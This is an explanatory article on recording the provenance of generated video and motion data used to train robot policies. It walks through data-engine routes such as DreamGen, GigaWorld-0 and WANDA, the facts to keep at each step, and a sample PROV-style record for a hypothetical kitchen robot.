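# Provenance of Generated Training Data in Robot Learning

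## What generated training data is and why its origin matters

Generated training data, in robot learning, is video and motion data that a generative model produced and that developers use to train a robot. It lets them show the robot rooms, lighting, objects and accidents that no camera recorded. The provenance of this data is its history, meaning the recordings, images, prompts, models and settings each piece came from and the checks that people or programs ran on it. That history matters because the robot will work in real rooms, and someone has to know which of them resemble the settings where it has been tested.

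### How a robot learns from demonstrations

A robot runs in a loop. Cameras and joint sensors measure the scene and the robot's own body, a program picks an action, motors carry it out, and new measurements show what happened. The learned program in the middle, which turns observations and instructions into actions, is the policy. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, write it as a probability distribution over actions:

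$$p(a_{t+1:t+k} \mid o_t, l)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$ (camera images plus joint positions), $l$ is an optional language instruction, and $a_{t+1:t+k}$ is the next $k$ actions. Most current policies predict a short sequence of actions at once because this keeps the movement coherent and limits how much small errors compound.

Developers commonly teach a policy by imitation. In teleoperation, a person steers a physical robot through the task while a computer stores what the sensors measured and what the robot did. The stored sequence of observations and actions from one attempt is called a trajectory. Training then adjusts the policy's parameters until, given the stored observations, it predicts actions close to the stored ones. Because training requires only matching pairs of observations and actions, it can also use generated data, such as observations that no camera recorded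 or actions that no robot performed.

A vision-language-action model is a policy built from a model that has already learned from large collections of images and text. Developers train that model further on robot trajectories until it outputs actions. The earlier training lets it recognise a cup and interpret a phrase like "the blue one", but it still has to learn how to handle objects from the trajectories. As Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, recognising a new cup does not establish how to grip it.

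### Why recordings run short

The internet was full of text and pictures before anyone trained a language model on them, but there is no similar stockpile of robot trajectories. *Teach and Grow* (2026) observes that most of the useful evidence about physical interaction does not exist until somebody runs a robot or a simulator. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that every hour on a real robot requires hardware, an operator, and a reset of the scene after each attempt. For *RoboDream* (2026), researchers needed about two hours to collect 50 teleoperated attempts, because someone had to put the objects back between trials.

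The resulting datasets are large for robotics but small for machine learning. Ye and colleagues count about 76,000 trajectories and 350 hours in DROID, a widely used public collection; AgiBot World Beta has about a million trajectories and just under 3,000 hours. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) puts the training data for popular vision-language-action models at tens of thousands of hours.

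The shortage is worst for situations where mistakes matter most. *Teach and Grow* lists near collisions, unstable grasps, and transparent or deformable objects among those that successful demonstrations rarely contain. Recording failures on purpose is impractical because repeated crashes could damage an expensive arm, and a failed attempt may break the object or leave the robot stuck. *ReShoot* (2026), citing earlier scaling studies, notes that variety in environments and objects matters more than the number of demonstrations, so more recordings of the same bench do not help much either.

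Developers can get around the shortage by filming people. The chip maker Nvidia trained GR00T 2, a robot model it presented in November 2026, on 402,730 hours of video from head-mounted cameras and 23,500 hours from teleoperated robots, according to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026). Developers can also have a model generate the footage.

### What a world foundation model adds

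Researchers have not settled what "world model" means, as Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Step Toward World Models*, document at length. Some use it for any internal representation that predicts the consequences of actions, others for video generators in particular. A world foundation model, in the sense needed here, is a large generative model that produces video of how a scene could unfold, given images, text or actions. Hou and colleagues treat the video case as a probability distribution too, this time over pictures. In words:

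$$p(\text{next frames} \mid \text{current view},\ \text{planned actions},\ \text{instruction})$$

A policy takes the current view and returns actions, while a world foundation model takes the current view, along with actions or a description of what should happen, and returns pictures of the future.

A data engine is a world foundation model and its surrounding tools, used to produce training data. DreamGen and GigaWorld-0 are two published examples. A developer with a hundred recordings from one kitchen can use a data engine to generate footage of the same task on a marble counter at dusk, without setting up and filming that scene.

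Generated video can look right but be physically wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that a model may generate visually plausible futures while losing track of contact, whether an object still exists, or whether the robot could perform the action. Video also contains no action labels. If nobody recorded the actions separately, a second model has to infer them from the frames. These inferred labels, called pseudo-actions, can be wrong even when the video is good.

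Tools for generating training data are now easy to get. In early June 2026 NVIDIA launched Cosmos 3, an open world foundation model that handles text, images, video, sound and actions, according to the trade outlet IT-Online. NVIDIA released it in versions of 16 and 64 billion parameters and lists "rare edge case video data generation" among its uses. In November the company released Cosmos Data Factory, a set of ready-made workflows that a coding agent can run from two typed prompts. One workflow changes the weather and lighting in existing footage, and another makes videos of rare events; in a demonstration, NVIDIA (2026) turned a single image of a warehouse into labelled videos of falls. The company claims, based on its own measurement, that datasets can be built up to 60 times faster than by traditional methods. Most of the examples involve driving, warehouses and defect inspection, so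 the release is better evidence that generating video now takes little effort than that robot policies have been trained on much of it.

### Real, simulated and generated data

Real data is recorded on a physical robot. Simulated data comes from a physics simulator, a program that computes how modelled objects move and what a modelled camera would see. Generated data comes from a generative model. Many trajectories do not fit any one of these definitions.

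*World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes training data that is partly recorded and partly generated. The researchers started with 100 recorded demonstrations of a robot putting an apple into a bowl in a kitchen. They ran the videos through Cosmos-Transfer2.5, a model that redraws footage while following the original outlines, and randomly generated five synthetic variants with different lighting, shadows, tabletops and object colours. They left the recorded actions and joint positions unchanged. Each resulting trajectory combines generated images with real robot motion, so labelling the whole trajectory either "real" or "generated" hides where part of it came from.

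Other pipelines mix all three kinds. In *CRAFT* (2026), researchers adapted real trajectories, replayed them in a simulator, extracted outlines from the simulated video, and used them to steer a video generator. *RoboRender* (2026) describes a generator that draws realistic images over a simulator's scene while keeping the simulator's action labels. Its developers had tuned the generator on roughly 130,000 samples from real robots.

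A practical solution is to label the origin of each part of a trajectory separately: images, actions, joint states, and instruction. Separate labels also make experiments easier to interpret. *RoboDream* compares a policy trained on real trajectories with one trained on the same trajectories but with generated images in place of the camera's. Average success was 36.3% with the camera images and 30.0% with the generated ones. On the task of putting a cube into a cup, it was 35% and 25%. Because the motion was identical, the comparison isolates the effect of the images, which a single label for the whole trajectory would have hidden. *RoboDream* interprets the result as a sign of high visual quality, but a reader could fairly take the drop on the cube task as evidence of the opposite.

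The generator's own training data is also mixed. NVIDIA first trained Cosmos 3 on 347.7 million video clips, then added action data and synthetic scenes of robots, traffic and warehouses. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports 61,300 hours of action data, of which about 5,400 come from robots and most of the rest show human hands filmed from a head-mounted camera. A generated frame therefore has several kinds of ancestors, meaning any recording, image, prompt or model from which it descends. A policy can inherit these ancestors even if its own dataset contains no generated clips. The training hours that Infobae gives for GR00T 2 all come from recordings, but NVIDIA built the model on Cosmos, so synthetic scenes may well have influenced it through its initial weights.

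### Why older habits of record-keeping do not carry over

Developers have trained robots on simulated data for years. Before running a simulator, somebody must specify the robot's geometry, where each object starts, the lights, gravity, and the settings of the physics solver. The simulator can then output quantities that are hard to measure in a real room, such as the exact position of every object and which surfaces are touching. Simulators approximate contact badly, and the friction value chosen for a floor may be a poor match for real tile, but an engineer can still look up that value two years later.

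A world foundation model generates video from a prompt, and perhaps an input image or a set of outlines, using billions of learned weights. The prompt template for the apple-and-bowl videos had slots for the table and the lighting. Those slots show what the researchers requested, but not whether the output matched. The model filled in everything the template did not mention from patterns in its training data. Because there is no scene file listing the contents and no friction value to look up, the only way to know what a generated video shows is to examine it.

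### A kitchen robot and a wet floor

Suppose a company builds a wheeled robot that carries dishes in restaurant kitchens. All its recordings come from dry floors, because nobody wanted to risk the robot on a wet one. The developers use a data engine to redraw some of the recordings with water on the tiles, and train the policy on both the original and redrawn recordings. They test the robot 40 times on dry floors, with 30 of those tests in daylight and 10 under evening lamps.

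A factor is one thing that varies, such as the wetness of the floor or the lighting. A condition is one combination of factor values, such as a wet floor under evening lamps, so two factors with two values each make four conditions. Training coverage is the set of conditions represented in the training data, split by whether the data is real, simulated or generated. In this kitchen, wet floors appear only in generated images. The evaluation set is the conditions in which the developers tested the policy, with the number of trials in each. Here, they ran 30 trials on a dry floor by day and 10 on a dry floor in the evening. An unevaluated condition is one that the developers expect in use but in which they have never tested the physical robot. Kitchen floors get wet, so both wet-floor conditions are unevaluated.

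The company could truthfully tell a buyer that it trained the robot on wet floors, but the buyer would probably conclude that the robot can cope with them.

Only the provenance reveals the second problem. The redrawn clips show wet-looking tiles, but their wheel commands come from a robot that was gripping dry ones. Gao and colleagues note that an image can leave friction uncertain, and here the image and the recorded motion contradict each other. Training on such pairs teaches the policy to move the same way whether or not the floor shines. Developers want this when only the lighting changes, but it is wrong for water, and the policy could end up driving across a puddle less cautiously than if its training data had contained none. A record that gives the origin of the images and the actions separately distinguishes these cases, which the label "wet" does not.

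### Three questions

Anyone who builds or judges such a robot has three things to find out:

1. What did the policy train on?
2. Which of that data changed what the policy does?
3. In which real conditions has nobody tested it?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Counting trajectories, for instance, partly answers the first but does little to answer the second. Ye and colleagues examined InternData-A1, a simulated dataset of 637,000 trajectories, and found that its movements were highly repetitive, with their key points clustered in a small region. They also cite work on humanoid robots in which performance from imitating synthetic demonstrations levelled off at a low level and did not improve with more data. A policy may have learned almost nothing from a million generated clips but changed how it brakes after training on a few hundred.

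The third question depends on how the developers chose their tests. Nvidia tried GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the robot had not practised, and average success rose from 40% with no demonstrations of the task to 95% with five. Infobae cites TechRepublic's finding, from Nvidia's own documentation, that the company had chosen the 50 from tasks where success already exceeded 80% after five demonstrations. The 95% is therefore valid for those tasks but a poor guide to how the robot would perform on other new ones.

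Where possible, the best way to find out whether a robot can handle a wet floor is to test it on one, and records of where its training data came from can't replace that test. But developers will always test only a small part of the range of conditions. Ten factors with three values each give 59,049 combinations, and at half an hour for a handful of trials in each, one robot working around the clock would need more than three years. Developers have to predict how the robot will behave in the remaining conditions from what its policy learned. When part of what it learned came from a generator, those predictions are only as good as the developers' knowledge of what the generator produced and what it left out.

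## How a generated trajectory is made and what to record at each step

A generated trajectory usually passes through several models before a policy trains on it, and each affects the result. These steps are cleanly separated in DreamGen, a data engine from researchers at NVIDIA and several universities. *DREAMGEN* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a video model on recordings of a robot, prompts it for new videos, infers the actions in them, and trains a policy on the videos and inferred actions.

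Each step involves facts that take seconds to record but that nobody can reliably reconstruct later. Regenerating the data is rarely practical. Generating 240,000 trajectories for one simulated benchmark, for example, took 54 hours on 1,500 GPUs.

### Fine-tuning the video model

A video model trained on internet footage may draw a convincing towel, but it has learned little about how one particular robot moves. In most of their real-robot experiments, Jang and colleagues therefore further trained an existing generator, WAN2.1, on teleoperated recordings. For GR1, a humanoid robot, they used 2,884 recordings of it picking up and putting down objects in a single lab. To preserve what the model had learned from the internet, they used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones.

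The sources at this point are the 2,884 recordings and everything WAN2.1 trained on. A record that lists only "WAN2.1" is incomplete, because that model could not have made these videos without the extra weights. The length of training also matters, since the team found that the best amount differed between models and datasets.

Small additions to the training data are the easiest to leave out of a record. For a Franka arm, the researchers first fine-tuned on 49,895 examples from DROID. The resulting videos held up in new surroundings but showed fine details such as grasping incorrectly, so the researchers added between 8 and 11 recordings of each task to correct the generated arm's grip. A record that rounded the total to 50,000 would omit these additions.

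Editing can also make it impossible for a later reader to match a trajectory to its source file, unless somebody keeps a record of where the file was cut. The recordings for SO-100, a low-cost arm, had several attempts in one file, so the researchers cut 10 files into 68 trajectories for one task and 13 files into 44 for the other.

### Prompting with a first frame and an instruction

The fine-tuned model needs a starting picture and a sentence describing the task. Jang and colleagues took the pictures by hand, moving the object between shots, and wrote the instructions for new behaviours themselves. For their simulated experiments, the pictures came from the simulator, so those videos derive partly from simulated data.

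In the real-robot experiments, the first frame is the only part of the video that a camera recorded. It determines the room, the object and the object's position, and the model generates everything after that. If the developers lose track of where they took the frame, they cannot tell which real rooms appear in their training data, or whether a test location is new to the robot. This matters especially for DreamGen, which used photographs of ten unfamiliar places for such tests without recording a robot in any of them.

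The team hopes to eventually start from one photograph and have an image model repaint the objects and the background. The first frame would then also be partly generated, so it would need its own record of the model, prompt and source photograph.

The record should also include the seed, the number that determines the random noise from which this kind of video generator starts. With the same picture and instruction, one seed may produce a video of the robot watering the plant, and another a video of it missing. Developers should keep the video as well, because a change of software or hardware can slightly alter the output even with the same seed.

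### Inferring the actions

The model that infers pseudo-actions is called an inverse dynamics model. DreamGen's version takes two frames and returns the sequence of actions between them:

$$\hat{a}_{t:t+H} = f_{\text{IDM}}(o_t,\ o_{t+H})$$

The hat marks an estimate, and $H$ is the length of the sequence. The researchers trained this model on real recordings, where they knew both the frames and the actions, then applied it to the generated video. It moves forward one frame at a time and predicts a whole sequence at each frame, so most time steps have several overlapping estimates. They gave it no instruction or joint readings because they wanted it to learn only the robot's dynamics.

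By default, the inverse dynamics model trained on the same recordings as the video model, but hammering was an exception. The video model had trained on ten recordings of hammering, while the inverse dynamics model had trained only on picking things up and putting them down, so the pseudo-actions for hammering came from a model that had never trained on the task. This may do no harm, since the model only has to relate visible arm movement to commands. But an engineer who later finds that the robot hammers weakly would want to know which recordings the inverse dynamics model had trained on.

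The inverse dynamics model's training set matters more when the physics changes. Suppose the company with the dish-carrying robot photographs a wet kitchen floor and generates a video in which the robot brakes and slides. An inverse dynamics model trained on dry floors has learned only from movement caused by the wheels. It would probably label the slide as a command to keep rolling, so the policy would learn to keep rolling on wet tiles.

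*GigaWorld-0* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes another data engine, whose inverse dynamics model receives only the pixels that show the robot arm. A segmentation model outlines the arm in each frame and removes everything else. This improves accuracy in cluttered scenes, but the pseudo-actions cannot reflect what happened to the object being handled, and an error in the outline can cause an error in the actions.

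DreamGen can also use latent actions in place of robot commands. A latent action is a code that summarises the visual change between two frames one second apart. The model that produces these codes needs no action labels, so it can train on any video. Jang and colleagues trained theirs on 5,721 hours of footage, about 39% of it showing people and about 6% from simulation. A latent action for a humanoid robot therefore comes from a model trained partly on video of human hands, although no human hand appears in the generated clip.

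Errors in a generated trajectory can come from the video or from the action labels, called pseudo-actions. To find out which, DreamGen replayed pseudo-actions on a simulated copy of the GR1 robot and found that most of the errors came from the videos. A developer can act on such a finding only if the record includes the exact versions of the video model and the labeling model.

### Training the policy

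A generated video comes with no joint sensor readings, so Jang and colleagues filled in the robot state (the joint positions) with zeros. This did not hurt performance in preliminary experiments.

Zero is a valid joint reading, so someone who later opens a file that uses zeros for missing measurements may think the robot held every joint at its reference position throughout the task. A separate marker for "not measured" prevents this mistake. It also preserves useful training options, such as processing real and generated actions with separate parts of the network, as if they came from different robots. The researchers who did this for the GR00T N1 policy suspect that it helped the policy cope with the zeros.

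The policy's starting weights are also part of the provenance. For 14 new behaviours, such as pouring water and ironing a shirt, the team trained GR00T N1 only on generated trajectories, 50 for each behaviour. It scored 43.2% on average, with partial credit for some tasks, against 11.2% after training on the pick-and-place recordings alone. Nobody had teleoperated the robot through the new behaviours, but every generated trajectory depends on the 2,884 pick-and-place recordings through both the video model and the inverse dynamics model, so describing the dataset as having "no human demonstrations" would be misleading.

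### Redrawing a real recording

Other methods start with an existing trajectory and change part of it. The company GigaAI built GigaWorld-0 to produce such data, and used a version of the engine to train a policy described in *GigaBrain-0* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

The simplest of these routes changes only the appearance and keeps the recorded motion, as in the apple-and-bowl videos. In GigaBrain-0's version, one model estimates how far each pixel is from the camera, an edge detector traces the outlines, and a video generator redraws the scene, constrained by those distances and outlines. The scene's layout is only approximately real because the distances are estimates.

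Changing an object's material can cause the same mismatch as the redrawn wet floor. If the prompt turns a cardboard box into a steel one, the recorded motion is still that of an arm lifting cardboard.

For GigaBrain-0, the researchers made about ten variants of each real clip. It would be a mistake to count these as ten independent pieces of evidence, since all of them contain the same grasp, made by the same operator at the same speed. Survey statisticians face this problem when they interview several people from one household, and their standard correction is useful here. With $n$ recordings, $m$ variants of each, and a correlation $\rho$ between variants of the same recording, the effective number of independent observations is:

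$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If 100 recordings have ten variants each, there are 1,000 clips. The ten variants of a recording all show the same grip, so for the question of how to grip the object, $\rho = 1$ and the 1,000 clips are worth 100. If the question is whether the policy can ignore the colour of the table, $\rho$ may be close to zero and the clips may be worth nearly 1,000. Even that figure is generous, because one generator drew all the clips, and if it draws glass badly, it will do so in clips from every recording.

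To limit repetition in its real data, the GigaBrain-0 team kept at most 50 recordings per task and removed near-identical ones. Developers can do the same with generated data if each variant carries the identifier of its parent recording. The identifier also lets them keep all variants of a recording together when they split clips into training and validation sets. Otherwise they will validate the policy on movements it has already trained on.

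### Moving the camera

A policy that learned from one camera position often fails from another. GigaWorld-0 can redraw a recording as if the robot had been standing somewhere else, but then the actions have to change too. The gripper must still meet the cup at the same place in the room, while the robot's base has moved. In simplified notation, the calculation in *GigaWorld-0* is:

$$K_t = T_B^{-1}\, T_A\, E_t$$

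$E_t$ is the recorded position and orientation of the gripper relative to the base. $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the old and new placements of the base in the room, and $K_t$ is where the gripper must now be relative to the base. If the robot reached 60 cm forward for a cup and the base moves back by 10 cm, it now has to reach 70 cm.

An inverse kinematics solver then finds the joint angles that put the gripper there. A simulator draws the arm in its new posture, and the video model generates the rest of the scene, including anything the original camera could not see.

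The gripper's path through the room is real. The joint angles are calculated, which makes them more trustworthy than angles inferred from pixels. But no robot has carried out the movement, so it may not be feasible. For example, an arm may be able to handle a full saucepan at a reach of 60 cm but struggle with it at 70 cm.

In this route, the source of the depth data and the use of physics correction vary from file to file without leaving a visible trace. For GigaBrain-0, Ye and colleagues used measured depth where they had it and estimated it where they did not. They also corrected some of the motion with a physics engine, as an optional step. The record for each trajectory should state whether depth was measured or estimated and whether the motion was corrected.

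### Replacing a human hand with a robot arm

GigaBrain-0 made robot data from first-person videos of people in EgoDex, a dataset that includes the 3D position of each wrist. It masked out the hands, treated the wrist positions as targets for a robot's gripper, and solved for the joint angles. A simulator then drew the arm, and the video model blended it into the scene.

The generated clip keeps the room, the objects and the path of the person's wrist from the original footage, but the robot arm, its joint angles and its grip on the object are invented. In the original footage, the person turned the jar lid with five fingers. The generated clip replaces the fingers with a gripper and leaves the lid's motion unchanged, so that motion is not evidence that a gripper could turn the lid.

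Matching videos of a person and a robot doing the same thing are scarce, so Ye and colleagues trained the GigaWorld-0 version of the generator on robot videos alone. They masked out the robot arm and trained the model to put it back. They then applied the model to videos of hands, though it had no training examples of hands being converted to robot arms. A developer who finds strange objects near the gripper should be able to see from the record that the clip began as a video of a person.

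### Rebuilding the scene in 3D

GigaWorld-0 can also build a scene in which a simulator computes the physics. It makes a 3D model of each object from a single photograph, or from an image that another model generated from text. It reconstructs the background from a few camera views. Another model generates plausible views to fill the gaps between them, and the system uses these as if a camera had taken them.

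The scene also needs physical properties. The researchers adjusted the simulated robot arm's friction, stiffness and damping until it moved like the real arm did in recordings. A vision-language model estimated each object's size, mass and friction from pictures of its 3D model.

An engineer can look up the friction value in the simulator, but it may be a language model's guess from a picture. If the record stores 0.4 without its source, a reader can't tell whether the value was guessed or measured. The arm's friction in the same scene is based on real recordings, so the record needs more than one source label for the physics.

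The robot's motions come either from a few demonstrations that the system adapts to new layouts or from a policy that learned by trial and error inside the simulator, in which case the policy is also an ancestor of the data. Developers may then run the appearance-changing model over the rendered video, which adds another generator to the chain.

GigaAI also filters its generated videos. Its system gives each one a composite quality score, then assigns it to early training or fine-tuning, or discards it. Developers should keep the scores and a count of the discarded videos. If nine out of ten clips of wet floors failed, the one that passed is weaker evidence than a clip from a batch in which nearly all passed. Developers should also record which version of the generator made each video, because the company made a faster one that produces video in a single step instead of dozens.

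### One demonstration, hundreds of trajectories

In *Worlds in One Demo*, Guo, Li and Shi (2026) teleoperated a wheeled robot through five household tasks, once each, and used WANDA to turn each demonstration into between 263 and 740 trajectories.

WANDA first reconstructs the room and the objects from the robot's cameras. A person marks the moments when the robot touches something, which takes 5 to 30 minutes per task including processing. WANDA then moves the object to new places and replays the contact segment, keeping the gripper in the same position relative to the object. A planner connects these segments with new driving and reaching movements. WANDA also varies where the robot stops and how it approaches, so that the policy learns to correct small errors.

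WANDA does not simulate forces. During contact it moves the object along its recorded path, so a grasp can never slip in the generated data. All 740 trajectories for the pouring task contain the same contact with the same teapot, so they effectively provide only one observation of how to hold it.

The expansion still helps a great deal. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting policy on only the single real demonstration, it made no progress on any task. With the generated trajectories, it completed an average of 54.8% of the subtasks over ten trials per task. Without the varied approaches and stopping positions, that figure fell to 15.7%. Much of the benefit came from training the policy to recover when it arrives slightly off target, which can't be seen from the number of trajectories alone.

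The team also trained a policy for Linearbot, a robot of a different shape, on 400 trajectories that were all derived from one demonstration by the first robot. On the physical Linearbot, the policy picked up the can in five of ten attempts and threw it away in three of those five. If a trajectory's file listed only the robot it depicts, a reader would assume that a Linearbot had recorded it.

Several steps use outside models. Nano Banana Pro, an image generator, paints out the robot to leave a clean background. Gemini 3.1 Pro picks the surfaces where objects could plausibly stand. SAM3D fills in the sides of objects that the camera missed, and Marble generates entire rooms from one photograph. Companies can update or withdraw hosted models, so a product name without a version and date may soon refer to a different model. People also occasionally correct a failed stage, and those corrections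 belong in the record.

The photographs are the most important thing to record. To test the policy in new scenes, Guo and colleagues photographed each scene, generated a world from the photograph, trained the policy in that world, and tested the robot in the real scene. They note that the generated worlds differ considerably from the real ones, so the policy still had to generalize. But a reader who sees "novel scenes" would probably not expect the training data to have been generated from photographs of those scenes. Recording the place and date of every photograph makes the overlap between training and test scenes easy to find.

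### Drawing over a simulator or predicting from actions

A developer who already knows how the robot should move can produce the video in two ways. In the first, a simulator computes the motion and a generator makes the images realistic. In the second, the generator receives the actions and predicts what the cameras would see, without a simulator.

NVIDIA's 2025 tools used separate models for rendering and prediction. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* presents Cosmos Transfer 2.5, which produces realistic images from simulated scenes, and Cosmos Predict 2.5, which generates video from text, images or other video. Cosmos 3 combines such functions. NVIDIA's published table of the model's inputs and outputs includes generating new video from text and video, and predicting video from actions. The model's name alone therefore no longer shows how a clip was made, so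 developers need to record which inputs they supplied.

A simulator computes an object's movement from stated, though approximate, physics. In direct prediction, a model takes the actions as input and predicts the outcome, such as whether a cup tips over. The action labels are therefore exact, but the outcome is only a prediction. DreamGen instead starts from a generated video and infers the actions from it, so its action labels are estimates.

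The source of the actions also matters. It may be a recording, a planner or an earlier policy, and an earlier policy would add its own training data to the trajectory's ancestry.

Cosmos-H-Dreams, a surgical model, adds another layer of provenance. NVIDIA trained it to reproduce the abilities of an earlier model, Cosmos-H-Surgical-Simulator, in fewer steps so that it could run in real time. The earlier model had learned from video synchronised with robot movements. Anyone who wants to know which operations shaped a clip from Cosmos-H-Dreams has to look up the training data of both models.

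### When the video model becomes the policy

The routes described so far all produce files that a developer could label, but a world action model does not need such files. Developers build it the same way as a vision-language-action model, except that they start from a video model. It often predicts what the cameras will see along with its actions.

NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* argues that such a policy needs fewer demonstrations because it starts with a sense of how objects move when a robot pushes, grips or drops them. NVIDIA sells this approach, so some caution is reasonable, but the idea has spread beyond its own models. The glossary in NVIDIA's *Pretrained to imagine, fine-tuned to act* notes that recent world action models often use Wan, the model family that includes DreamGen's WAN2.1. Wan models can therefore influence a policy through the clips they generate or directly through their weights.

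Provenance is harder to establish on the second path. *Cosmos 3* lists a policy for the DROID robot among the model's variants. Like GR00T 2, this policy inherits what its Cosmos model learned earlier, even if the records of its own fine-tuning data are complete. NVIDIA counts 767 million images and 8 million action samples in that earlier training. Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026) gives nearly a billion images and 400 million "real and synthetic videos". The two sources may be counting different things, but a developer cannot tell from the published totals how much of the backbone's training data was synthetic.

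This earlier training changes what the policy can do. NVIDIA compared two DROID policies fine-tuned with the same recipe, data and computing budget. The one that started from a basic version of Cosmos 3 had a 28.1% success rate on the RoboLab benchmark, while the one that started from a version also trained on actions from many domains had a 36.8% success rate. As described, the two starting versions differed in their training data, so the result is better evidence that pretraining data shapes the policy than that the improvement comes from the architecture, which NVIDIA says it clearly shows. A record of only the fine-tuning files would not show this difference, because both policies used the same files.

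The best a developer can do is to keep the exact starting checkpoint, along with whatever its maker has published about the training data.

### Minimum facts for each route

For every route, the record must include each model's exact version, settings and seed, and an identifier for each source recording. The other facts to record depend on the route.

| Route | Real ancestors | Invented or calculated parts | Minimum facts to keep |
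|---|---|---|---|
| Video from a first frame, with inferred actions (DreamGen) | Robot recordings; photograph used as first frame | All later frames; pseudo-actions; zeros for robot state | Base model and extra weights; fine-tuning set; first frame and its location; prompt; inverse dynamics model and its training set; marker for missing state |
| Appearance change | Actions, joint readings and original video | Surfaces, colours and lighting; often depth | Parent recording; prompt; depth and edge tools |
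| Viewpoint change | Gripper's path through the room; visible parts of the scene | Joint angles; areas hidden from the original camera | Old and new base and camera positions; whether depth was measured; solver; any physics correction |
| Human hand to robot arm | Human video; wrist positions | Arm, joint angles and grip | Source video; segmentation model; robot model; how wrist positions became gripper targets |
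| 3D reconstruction with simulated physics | Photographs; robot recordings used for calibration; any demonstrations | Unseen surfaces and views; objects' mass and friction; new motions | Which views are real; source of each physical value; simulator settings; origin of the motions |
| One demonstration into many (WANDA) | One demonstration; photographs of scenes | Object placements; driving and reaching movements; generated rooms | Contact segments; robot that made the demonstration; place and date of each photograph; manual corrections |
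| Drawing over a simulator | Any recordings or scans used to build the scene | Motion (calculated); appearance (generated) | Scene file; simulator version and settings; inputs given to the generator |
| Prediction from actions | Starting images; recorded actions, if any | Everything that happens after the start | Source of the actions; starting images; any earlier model that the generator learned to reproduce |
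| World action model | Real pretraining data; robot recordings used for fine-tuning | Synthetic pretraining data, present only through the weights | Starting checkpoint; published account of its training data; fine-tuning set and recipe |

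## Building the provenance record

The facts in the table above tend to end up in different places. The seed is in a generation log, the filter's threshold is in a script, and perhaps only the photographer remembers where a first frame came from. A provenance record is a machine-readable account that connects these facts. An engineer can use it to trace a policy checkpoint back to the recordings behind it, or to find every policy trained on data derived from a bad recording.

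A developer can reasonably judge generated data by the policy's performance alone, but only in conditions where somebody tests the robot, because elsewhere there is no performance to judge. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) describes a way of thinking in which people judge synthetic data by how well the resulting model performs, whereas recorded data can serve as evidence when someone can trace it to its origin.

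### A graph of things, processes and people

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published a general model for provenance records called PROV. It describes history as a graph with three kinds of node. An entity is a thing with fixed content, such as a video file, a prompt or a set of model weights. An activity happens over a period of time, such as a generation job or a training run. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for an activity.

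The provenance record relies mainly on three links. An activity "used" an entity, an entity "was generated by" an activity, and one entity "was derived from" another. For example, a redrawn clip was generated by a redrawing job, the job used a recording, and the clip was derived from that recording.

Under PROV's rules, software cannot infer the derivation link from the other two links. Suppose one job uses 100 recordings and generates ten variant clips from each, 1,000 in total. If the record links only the job to its inputs and outputs, there are 100,000 possible pairs of recording and clip, and only 1,000 of them are correct. Developers who want to know which clips came from a particular recording have to record the derivation links as well.

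Once they do, finding ancestors and descendants means following arrows. If $y \to x$ means that $y$ was derived from $x$, then:

$$\text{Ancestors}(y) = \{x : y \to \cdots \to x\} \qquad \text{Descendants}(x) = \{y : y \to \cdots \to x\}$$

*Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance* (Ortega, Wiest and colleagues, 2026) applies PROV to 4,000 simulated runs of a small wheeled robot driving to a goal. The researchers extended ROBOVAST, an open-source test framework, to collect provenance while it ran the tests. The resulting graph records floor plans, scenarios and robot settings as entities, each test run as an activity, and the robot as an agent. It contains 307,127 statements, or about 77 per run. The researchers stored it in JSON-LD, a text format that lets software join separately written files into one searchable graph.

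One example query returns every input file behind a given test, and another returns the failure rate for each scenario. The robot failed in 290 runs, but in 80 of them it had started inside the safety margin that its software keeps around walls, so the test setup was at fault. Someone who had the results but not the starting positions could easily have blamed the robot's navigation.

### One complete record

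The study used no generative model, but the same structure works for generated data. Here is a record, with shortened hashes, for an imaginary clip from the company with the dish-carrying robot. It follows the clip from a real recording to a policy checkpoint.

```
entity clip-0417
  origin: real
  robot: cart-02      site: kitchen-A      date: 2026-03-12
  floor: dry          light: daylight      operator: op-5
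  hash: 9f2c

entity prompt-63
  text: "wet floor tiles, evening lamps"
  written_by: build-agent-4

entity tuning-set-7
  members: clip-0417 and 299 other recordings

entity generator-3.1
  derived_from: base-model-X (weights), tuning-set-7 (weights)
  base_training_data: undisclosed (checked 2026-04-02)
  hash: 41aa

activity redraw-8812
  used: clip-0417, prompt-63, generator-3.1, depth-tool-2.0
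  seed: 77120         settings: config-9   code: 5e1b
  time: 2026-04-02 14:06
  agent: build-agent-4, acting for engineer-2

entity video-8812
  generated_by: redraw-8812
  derived_from: clip-0417 (content), prompt-63 (content),
                generator-3.1 (weights)
  hash: c703

entity trajectory-8812
  derived_from: video-8812 (content), clip-0417 (content)
  images: generated, from video-8812
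  actions: real, from clip-0417
  joint_readings: real, from clip-0417
  instruction: real, from clip-0417
  requested_condition: wet floor, evening
  realised_condition: unchecked
  hash: 18be

activity filter-run-55
  used: trajectory-8812, filter-1.4
  measures: image quality only             threshold: 0.80

entity decision-8812
  generated_by: filter-run-55
  score: 0.86         result: accepted

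entity dataset-lock-12
  members: trajectory-8812 and 11,999 others, with hashes
  decisions: decision-8812 and 11,999 others

activity training-31
  used: dataset-lock-12, start-checkpoint-B
  mixture: 70% real, 30% generated         code: 77d0
  draw_log: draws-31

entity policy-31
  generated_by: training-31
  derived_from: dataset-lock-12 (training),
                start-checkpoint-B (weights)
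  hash: e5f9
```

In a full record, the depth tool, the filter, the base model and the starting checkpoint would each have an entry like the generator's.

Together, the trajectory's four origin lines and the entry for clip-0417 show the mismatch between the requested wet floor and the dry-floor wheel commands. A short script could list every trajectory with this kind of mismatch before anyone trains on it. The record also shows that the filter measured only image quality, so nobody has yet confirmed that the tiles look wet.

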